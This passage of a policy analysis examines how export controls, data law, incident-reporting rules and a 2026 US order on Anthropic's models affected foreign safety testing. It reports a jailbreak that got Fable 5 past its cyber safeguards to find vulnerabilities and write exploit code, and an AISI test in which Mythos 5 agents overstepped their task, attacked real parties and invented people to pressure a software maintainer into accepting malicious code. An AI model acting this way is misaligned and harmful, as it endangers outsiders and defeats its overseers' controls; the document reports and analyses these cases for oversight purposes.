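荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine *South Reviews*, set out the draft thresholds in China's Announcement No. 48. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of these conditions:

- training used at least 10²⁶ operations
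- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

Training on what Chinese law calls "important data" would also lead to a restriction, and training on "core data", the most sensitive class, to a ban. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but its ranking would bring it within the rule. Of the four, only ERNIE 5.0 is closed. The controls don't cover published versions of the other three because they are already public. The thresholds may change in the final catalogue.

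Some of these conditions depend on test results. Besides the top-ten ranking, the draft would restrict an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) if it could break a task into at least 20 steps and reached set scores for accuracy and success. A developer would have to test its model to know whether the rule applied. A strong result could bring the model under the restrictions, which gives the developer a reason to publish less or to avoid tests it expects the model to do well on. An outside evaluation could also bring the model under the restrictions, without the developer's consent.

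Under the draft, the test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from China to a place abroad, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a record of the commerce ministry's answers to reporters. Access through an app, website or programming interface doesn't count as an export of the model's technology. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad does, although the developer could get an automatic licence if it used its own foreign cloud. A British institute could therefore query a restricted Chinese model online without an export licence, but the developer would need one to lend the institute unpublished weights.

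Future open-source releases would receive automatic licences, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The ministry's list of other cases for easier licensing includes work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources. It doesn't include safety testing, even though the ministry gave loss of control over AI as one reason for the rules. A developer might present a joint safety test as joint research, but the ministry hasn't said whether it would accept that. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, would get easier terms for some technology sharing.

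The draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. A test report that gave a model's score on such tasks would probably reveal neither technology, but one detailed enough for another laboratory to repeat the work might. The detailed kind is also the most helpful to a foreign institute.

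The registration duty already applies. According to China's Ministry of Commerce, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It must state the recipient, the country, and the technology's purpose and expected value. Lending weights confidentially to a foreign institute would probably count as licensing, while sending a test score would not.

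The trigger for foreign control follows the case of Manus, a developer of AI agents that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to be sold to Meta. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. According to 荣, the case pushed China towards the new controls.

### Article 36 of China's Data Security Law

Article 36, in force since September 2021, matters more for incident reports than the export catalogue does. It bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in mainland China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. It applies to any amount of data and has no exemption for safety information, emergencies or data that is already public.

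Whether the article applies depends largely on who receives the information. The Chinese term for law enforcement can include regulators as well as the police. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can fine developers, so the article probably covers it. Britain's AISI can't fine anyone and tests models by agreement, so the article probably doesn't cover it. CAISI has no enforcement powers either, but it belongs to the department that enforces US export controls, so a cautious Chinese lawyer might not assume that it is exempt.

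Whether Article 36 applies also depends on where the data is stored. DeepSeek stores users' conversations in China, so if its app harmed someone in France, the company would probably need Chinese approval to send that person's conversation to the AI Office. If a French host ran the same model from published weights, the conversation would be stored in France and Article 36 wouldn't apply.

The authorities can fine a company that breaks the article up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, they can fine it up to 5 million yuan and revoke its business licence. Separate rules restrict exports of important data and personal information, and a 2021 rule limits what companies may tell foreigners about undisclosed software flaws.

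### Duties to report incidents

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have. Developers of these models, even open-weight ones, must test them, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

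The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply, sets fixed periods for reporting "without undue delay". The periods start when the developer learns of its model's involvement in an incident.

| Incident | First report due to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
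| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and test results around the time of launch, so the EU routinely asks for unpublished evaluations.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrower than the EU's and covers catastrophic harm, some thefts of model weights, losses of control that cause injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the office regular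 summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

California's SB 53 and China's draft both set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese model trained at that scale could therefore fall under California's reporting rules while China restricts its core technology. It is uncertain how far SB 53 applies to a developer with no office in California, since the act has no special rules for foreign companies.

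Authorities may not be able to pass on what they receive. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it may share them with a foreign regulator if the two have a confidentiality arrangement. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and lets the state send them to the federal government, but makes no provision for sending them to a foreign authority. If an American developer reported an incident only to California, European officials might have to learn of it from the developer or the federal government.

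Few public counts of incident reports exist so far. California's first annual summary, which will be anonymous and aggregated, is due in January 2027, the same month New York's law takes effect. The AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish how many reports it receives. Without these counts, it is hard to test whether a restriction has reduced reporting, and most restrictions on DeepSeek began before anyone could have compiled a baseline.

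No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, from August 2025. Article 55 still binds any company that places a sufficiently powerful model on the EU market, but a company that hasn't signed must show compliance in another way. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Italian measures against DeepSeek described earlier are based on privacy and consumer law, not on the AI Act.

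### What each developer may send abroad

The table shows how these rules apply to a developer that wants to give safety information to a foreign authority, assuming that no classified material is involved and the recipient isn't under sanctions.

| What the developer sends | US developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation | Lawful | Almost certainly lawful, though Article 36 has no exemption for public data |
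| Unpublished test result | Usually lawful; may need a licence if it reveals controlled technology | Usually lawful to a testing institute; probably needs approval if the recipient is a regulator |
| Access through a programming interface | Lawful unless a directive requires a licence | Outside the draft export controls |
| Unpublished weights | May need a licence | Must register if the technology is listed; would need a licence under the draft |
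| Incident log | Usually lawful, and the EU may require it | Probably needs approval if the log is in mainland China and the recipient is a regulator |

Suppose an American developer finds before launch that its model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and wants AISI to check the result. If the developer has published the finding, it can send the document to AISI. If not, it has to decide whether the document contains controlled technology. The conclusion and the score almost certainly don't. It's less clear whether the prompts that produced the dangerous answers, and the answers themselves, do, because they may contain information about making a weapon. The developer could send a summary immediately and ask the Commerce Department about the rest.

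AISI needs access to the model to repeat the test. Ordinary export rules allow access through a programming interface, but a directive like the one of June 2026 would require a licence first. The developer could still describe its own results, since a ban on access doesn't obviously cover a report about the model, but AISI would have to rely on that description without repeating the test.

An incident log is easier to send from the United States because no general rule forbids it, although the developer may have to remove customers' personal data. The log might also reveal a working jailbreak. US controls on hacking tools exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, but it is unclear how the exemption applies to language model jailbreaks.

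If a Chinese developer releases an open-weight model, AISI can download the weights and run its own tests without asking anyone in China. The developer could contribute what it hasn't published, such as its internal tests, details of the training data and records of misuse. Sending AISI a summary of internal tests seems lawful unless the summary contains important data or restricted technology.

If the AI Office demands the same summary under Article 91, EU law requires the developer to answer, but Article 36 probably requires it to get approval first. The AI Act provides a partial way round this conflict. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for the AI Office, including the model's evaluation results. The representative can hand over that copy without drawing on data stored in China. However, the developer must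 first move the documents to Europe lawfully, and Chinese officials might regard the arrangement as evasion.

This doesn't work for incident logs, which don't exist until something goes wrong. The Code allows as little as two days for a first report, while Article 36 sets no deadline for the Chinese authorities to decide. A developer's European staff could write a first notice based on what users there have told the company, then add the log once the company had approval. If approval never came, the AI Office would know that an incident had happened but might not learn why.

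Article 36 does not apply to a log held by a European host, but Article 55 requires the developer, not the host, to report incidents. The host does not have to share the log with the developer unless a contract or another law requires it, so the developer may never hear of the incident.

### Where caution may do the blocking

In many of these cases, developers must judge for themselves whether a rule applies. Chinese exporters must decide whether their technology falls within the registration duty, according to 央视新闻, and American companies normally classify their own exports. A wilful breach of US export rules carries up to 20 years in prison, while breaking most voluntary promises to share test results carries no legal penalty. So a company lawyer who is unsure whether a test report contains controlled technology has good reason to advise against sending it, even if a court would have allowed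 it.

A Chinese developer that is legally required to give the AI Office an incident log and withholds it faces a maximum fine of at least €15 million, far more than the 5 million yuan it could owe for breaking Article 36. But its staff and main business are in China, and losing its business licence there would cost more than either fine.

Some evidence suggests the Chinese rules are milder in practice than on paper. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within about a week of the announcement, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. But the account had an interest in reassuring foreign readers, and these were commercial releases, which the ministry had said it would make easy. The commentary also reports that companies consulted on the draft now mainly wanted to know whether clearer operating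 guidance would follow.

The legal texts don't show how often developers withhold information they could lawfully share. "Is informed" letters go to individual companies and may never become public. A refused request under Article 36 may also leave no public record, and a report that a lawyer blocked is even less likely to leave one. The texts also don't show how quickly officials make decisions, which matters a great deal when a developer has two days to report an incident. Answering these questions requires evidence from cases in which a restriction interrupted a developer's work with a foreign testing body.

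## The 2026 US restrictions on Claude and on foreign safety testing

In June 2026, the United States barred every foreign national from two of Anthropic's models. The order lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic added a safeguard and promised the US government more access to its future models. In September, the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from AISI, the British government's testing body, until US officials had reviewed them.

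### The order and Anthropic's reply

On 9 June Anthropic launched one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards passed requests on risky subjects such as cybersecurity to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and was offered only through Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix software flaws.

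The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It covered the company's foreign staff as well as its customers, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making them look weak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which they had described only verbally.

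The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Claude. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After the order ended, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had disclosed somewhat less in its statement of 12 June, which mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

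Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but argued that it added almost no danger. When it gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models, including Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

The Kimi K2.7 result matters to the case for an export control because the US order didn't apply to a Chinese model. If Anthropic is right, the order took a tool away from foreign defenders while foreign attackers could get the same results elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only what was in Amazon's report, so it couldn't show what else someone might have got from Fable 5 by developing the technique further. A government that had just heard of a weakness in the safeguards could reasonably want to know that before leaving the model online.

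The company also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It said that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all launches. Universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once, are more serious. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

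### How access returned

During the next two weeks Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), the officials said they would lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with their security concerns. The article relies on unnamed people for its account of the talks, but it has better evidence for the outcome, a letter from Lutnick dated 26 June. In it, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners".

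All of those partners were American. The letter didn't mention Fable 5, which stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. At that stage the government seems to have cared more about choosing the users than about the safeguards Anthropic had built for the general public.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated with the government over access for foreign partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports, citing CNBC's sources, that the government now decides which organisations get the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary.

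### The new safeguard and its cost

Anthropic's main technical concession was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks exchanges with the main model and blocks those that look harmful. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks an exchange, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that the US testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

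A classifier can mistakenly let a harmful request through or block a harmless one. Anthropic deliberately accepts more mistaken blocks by stopping some requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only this "safety margin", not the dangerous abilities beyond it. Fable 5 already had a wider margin than any earlier Claude model, and the company says Amazon's technique did not get past it.

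The new classifier raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase. In July, users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that an outside benchmarking company found that the model's weights hadn't changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

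Better figures exist for its successor, Fable 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September alongside Mythos 5.1. The two share the same weights, so any difference in their scores comes from the safeguards. According to paddo, Anthropic's own results show Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. That gap reflects all the cyber safeguards together, and the June classifier's share of it is unknown.

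Part of the concession didn't last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models states that Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, before the order. The new model also lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, which was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic was openly allowing this less than three months after the order, in a model with stronger cyber abilities. Perhaps both sides had accepted that such searches do little harm. The government may also have valued Anthropic's other promises more.

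### The promises to the US government

Anthropic made four voluntary commitments when the order ended. The right-hand column compares them with what a safety institute in another country could expect.

| Subject | What Anthropic promised the US government | What a foreign institute gets |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Chosen agencies can test leading models and their safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff | Nothing specified |
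| Jailbreaks and misuse | Quick notice of significant cases, new safeguards to test, and threat reports before publication | The reports that Anthropic publishes |
| Joint research | Dedicated teams, computing power and expertise in attacking safeguards | Any results that the partners publish |
| A common standard | Work with officials and other developers on shared, voluntary rules for security and evaluation | A standard that other countries could copy |

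The order didn't produce all of these commitments. Anthropic had worked with US agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The executive order on early government access, signed on 2 June, had already asked for models up to 30 days before release. The new proposals seem mostly to expand existing work, such as by adding staff and computing power for government testing.

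The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Without one, officials had no agreed threshold for acting on Amazon's report. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and its proposal of 30 June would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do
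- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same, and low on the second, because it was narrow. It might score higher on the third, since it doesn't seem to have needed much skill. The proposal didn't explain how to combine the scores, so a government could accept all four criteria and still disagree with the developer about the total.

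Another weakness of the first criterion is that it measures a jailbreak against what is already available, so the same dangerous ability scores lower each time a rival releases a stronger model. That makes sense for deciding which flaw to fix first, but it is a less reliable guide to how much danger the public faces, because every developer could cite the others' models to justify a low score. A permissive developer in one country would also lower the scores of jailbreaks everywhere else.

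For the most severe cases, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also set up a team to monitor reports around the clock and a programme through which outside researchers can submit possible jailbreaks. Because these measures are not limited to the US government, they may help foreign researchers more than the four commitments do.

### How much leverage the order gave

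The June order comes close to demonstrating leverage, because Anthropic changed its safeguards, regained access and extended the change to users in other countries. In his letter, Lutnick tied the partial clearance to Anthropic's work on the risks, so timing isn't the only evidence that the two are linked.

The conditions were unusually favourable to the government. Anthropic couldn't quickly move beyond the reach of US law, and it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing only weeks earlier. Officials had also told it how to end the restriction, so readmission seems to have been likely and within Anthropic's control, both of which leverage requires in the earlier worked example.

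OpenAI's behaviour fits Drezner's argument that much of the effect of sanctions comes from the threat of them. In late June two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time US officials had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed without an export order, perhaps partly because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

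It is less clear that the government's leverage made anyone safer. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the classifier blocked help that people could easily get elsewhere, and it interrupted legitimate work. Early access could help more, because officials may find a serious fault before the public gets the model, but they already had some. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, so safety may not have been its only motive.

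The case is a poor guide to what a foreign government could achieve. US export controls apply to an American developer's business worldwide, whereas Italy can only close its own market to DeepSeek. The June order shows that a government can quickly change the safeguards of a developer under its own jurisdiction, but not that refusing entry to one national market would have the same effect.

### What AISI could test before September

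AISI depends on developers agreeing to give it access, and it had worked closely with Anthropic. In what it called an "ongoing collaboration", the institute tested an unreleased version of Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developer didn't intend. By September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

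In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which tested the predecessor of Mythos 5. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI also kept its access after the June order. In late July it was testing Mythos 5 with the cyber classifiers turned off, even though only approved US organisations could still use the model commercially. Limits on commercial use therefore don't necessarily keep out a foreign government's testers.

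### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute until after release, and that comparable US organisations had received it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access, which had previously been attributed only to unnamed sources. Anthropic's announcement said the model was available only to a set of US organisations, but the company didn't publicly explain why AISI was excluded.

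OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. In response to the reports about Mythos 5.1, the British government confirmed that AISI had tested Astra before its release. So American developers weren't all treating AISI the same way at the start of September.

On 24 September *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed *Politico*'s report to Bloomberg the next day. An unnamed US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and gave a second reason: "Because they're American companies".

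The request became public two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering those models. Neither company confirmed that it had withheld them from AISI. *Politico* reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far.

The same US official said that the policy applied to every new frontier model. It could have applied to GPT-6 Astra if US reviewers had finished early enough for AISI to test it before launch. If they hadn't, either the official overstated the policy or OpenAI didn't follow it. The press reports don't establish which of these happened.

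It is also unclear why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The obvious explanation is the White House policy, but Anthropic may also have hesitated because of earlier safety incidents. In August, after Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests, it paused some outside cyber evaluations, as Ticong noted. One of those incidents had occurred at the institute, so Anthropic may have been reluctant to give it a stronger model. The *Financial Times* reported that US testers got the model, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

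A US request to test first is milder than a ban on foreign tests, but it can have the same effect. If a developer launches a model as soon as US officials have finished, AISI has no time to test it before release. AISI can still find faults afterwards, but people will be using the model before the developer can fix them.

US reviewers may not be able to do AISI's work for it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more cases like it because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

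A developer with a legal duty under a British law of that kind would have a good reason to decline an informal request like the White House's, which had no evident legal force. The law would help much less against an export control, because the developer would then have to break either British or American law, much as a Chinese developer might have to choose between the AI Act and Article 36.

The dispute may have ended quickly. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters got no immediate response from the president's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal is therefore less well supported than the request, which a British official had confirmed.

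### The delay at ENISA

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had more trouble getting access than AISI did. Talks with Anthropic began in late May, and the company offered the EU access in early June. The EU lost that access within days because of the Commerce order, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after Mythos 5.1 had replaced it as Anthropic's latest restricted model. The European Commission confirmed that ENISA had the older model but not the newer one.

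The order explains only part of this three-month delay. It was in force for 18 days, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that the two sides also argued for months about the nature and scope of the access. But the end of the order didn't restore the EU's position, because the government still had to approve foreign partners for Mythos 5.

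ENISA got GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. That isn't a fair comparison with Mythos 5, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was the obstacle. OpenAI had released its model, while Mythos 5 had never been on general sale, and neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received.

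European pressure may also have helped. Thirty members of the European Parliament called for access in May. The Commission gained enforcement powers under the AI Act on 2 August, and it said it would seek access if necessary. ENISA got Mythos 5 about five weeks later. The Commission hasn't said whether the pressure led to this access, so the timing is at most a hint that the EU had leverage of its own.

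### The November models

AISI probably tested Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic launched it on 9 November. Within two days of the launch, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and listed a section called "UK AISI Testing", numbered among the alignment tests. AISI must have done this work before Anthropic published the card, but the heading doesn't show how long AISI had or whether it could also test the model's cyber abilities.

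It is unclear whether AISI tested OpenAI's November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before release. The table sets out the evidence for each launch.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI have access before launch? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes, to attack its safeguards | Anthropic's statement |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Press report, later acknowledged by AISI's director |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | British government |
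| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Probably not | Press reports about the White House request |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Probably | Section heading in the system card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Unclear | None either way |

Some outside testing continued in the United States throughout. METR, a non-governmental evaluator, recorded its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, the day before *Politico* published its story. METR (2026) examined whether the model could automate AI research, a different question from those AISI asks about cyberattacks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication, though METR approved the final text.

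### The incident in AISI's own tests

Safety information also crossed borders that summer. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it normally did to measure a model's full capabilities.

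AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

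The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, the American platform that hosts the project, and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users involved. It also contacted other affected parties and searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

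AISI disclosed its own part in the incident. It had set up some tasks incorrectly, so that going beyond the intended limits appeared to be the only way to succeed. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs in real time. Other evaluators in any country could act on these details.

Anthropic promised to work with AISI on the case, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Each published an investigation on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task. AISI's researchers recreated the test in a simulation. Their report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often convinced itself, on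 poor grounds, that its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers got similar results with other developers' models, so the findings are useful beyond Anthropic.

After the disclosure, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its September system card, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber tests, including AISI's and several of its own. The British test contributed to this change only weeks after the US government had barred foreigners from the same model.

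### How much information was lost

AISI lost early access to at least one model in September, but incident reporting continued. Anthropic was still investigating the July incident at the time, and it and AISI published their findings on the same day in October. AISI could report the incident without anyone's permission because the records were its own. A pre-release test, however, requires the developer to hand over the model, so the developer's government can stop it with a request.

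But AISI had those records only because Anthropic had let it test Mythos 5. If the White House request had been in force in July and had covered models already released, there might have been no incident to report. So when a test doesn't take place, a later incident report may be lost too, and nobody would know it was missing.

The July finding also came seven weeks after Mythos 5's launch, even though AISI and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours beforehand. Tests after release can reveal serious problems that earlier ones missed. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI had discovered the behaviour, and its main loss before Mythos 5.1's launch may have been the chance to check this improvement by repeating its July test on the new model.

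The exclusion from Mythos 5.1 and the delay at ENISA are well documented, and they show that foreign public bodies lost testing time in 2026. The US order clearly contributed to ENISA's delay. The White House's link to the Mythos 5.1 exclusion is plausible but rests on press reports. No evidence has emerged that US testers missed a dangerous flaw that AISI would have caught in September. Such evidence would be hard to find, because learning what a cancelled test would have revealed requires running it later on the same version of the model, with the same safeguards turned off.

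## Cases in which market access was used to change a developer's conduct

The June order on Claude came from the developer's own government, but since January 2025 several foreign governments have restricted access to their markets, and some developers changed their products in response. The value of those changes depends on what the government demanded, what it withheld, what the developer changed, whether the change applied worldwide and whether anyone checked it. Governments can also use market access against safety, as when the Pentagon used its buying power to try to make Anthropic drop limits on military uses of Claude.

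### South Korea and DeepSeek

DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea in January 2025. Investigators soon found that the app was contacting the servers of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, without telling users. In February, DeepSeek removed it from the country's app stores. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the suspension as voluntary, and *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) calls it self-imposed. DeepSeek therefore gave up new downloads before the regulator had finished its investigation, which fits Drezner's view that much of the effect of sanctions comes from the threat of them.

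The Personal Information Protection Commission concluded on 23 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data and prompts abroad without permission, and it told the company to stop the unlawful transfers and delete the data it had already exported. Five days later, DeepSeek published a privacy policy in Korean and downloads resumed. The policy let users refuse the transfer of their data to several companies in China and the United States, according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper.

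According to Lee, DeepSeek formally notified the commission that it accepted the recommendations, but The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that it accepted them only in part.

The commission could read the new policy and monitor what the app sent from a phone in Seoul. But it could not confirm that DeepSeek had deleted data already in China, because that would require inspecting machines in a country that restricts foreign audits. The policy refers to South Korean law, and the commission also had no power to make DeepSeek offer the same choice to users elsewhere.

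### Two Italian cases against DeepSeek

On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to block people in Italy from its chatbot. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025) noted that the authority relied solely on data protection law. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice centre, reports that the service returned after DeepSeek took corrective measures and made commitments on data protection, but Reuters still listed the block in its record of January 2026. Because the outcome is unclear, the case is weak evidence on whether restricting market access changes a developer's conduct.

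The second case is better documented. In June 2025 the Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, began investigating DeepSeek for failing to warn users that it might produce false information ("hallucinations"). DeepSeek proposed commitments in September and revised them in November. The authority made them binding and closed the case, according to a January 2026 Reuters report published in The Star (*Italy closes probe into DeepSeek*).

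DeepSeek agreed to show warnings in Italian to users who have an internet address in Italy or write in Italian, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). A reporter who checked the website that week found a longer warning on the Italian version than on the English one. DeepSeek also promised to translate its terms into Italian and to add an extra banner for legal, medical and financial questions.

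Other commitments concern the model itself and, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, include training on question-and-answer pairs, reinforcement learning (training that rewards better answers) and real-time access to reputable sources. DeepSeek can't easily confine better training to Italy, so these commitments could help users everywhere. They are also the hardest to enforce, because the Italian Competition Authority (2026) accepted in its April announcement that current technology can't prevent hallucinations entirely, and it gave no target for reducing them.

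Italy's antitrust authority got DeepSeek to change its product without banning it from the market. It gave the company 120 days to comply before it could impose fines, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*. A developer of any nationality could answer the complaint, and the French developer Mistral and the Turkish company behind the chatbot Nova AI made commitments similar to DeepSeek's.

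### The blocks on Grok

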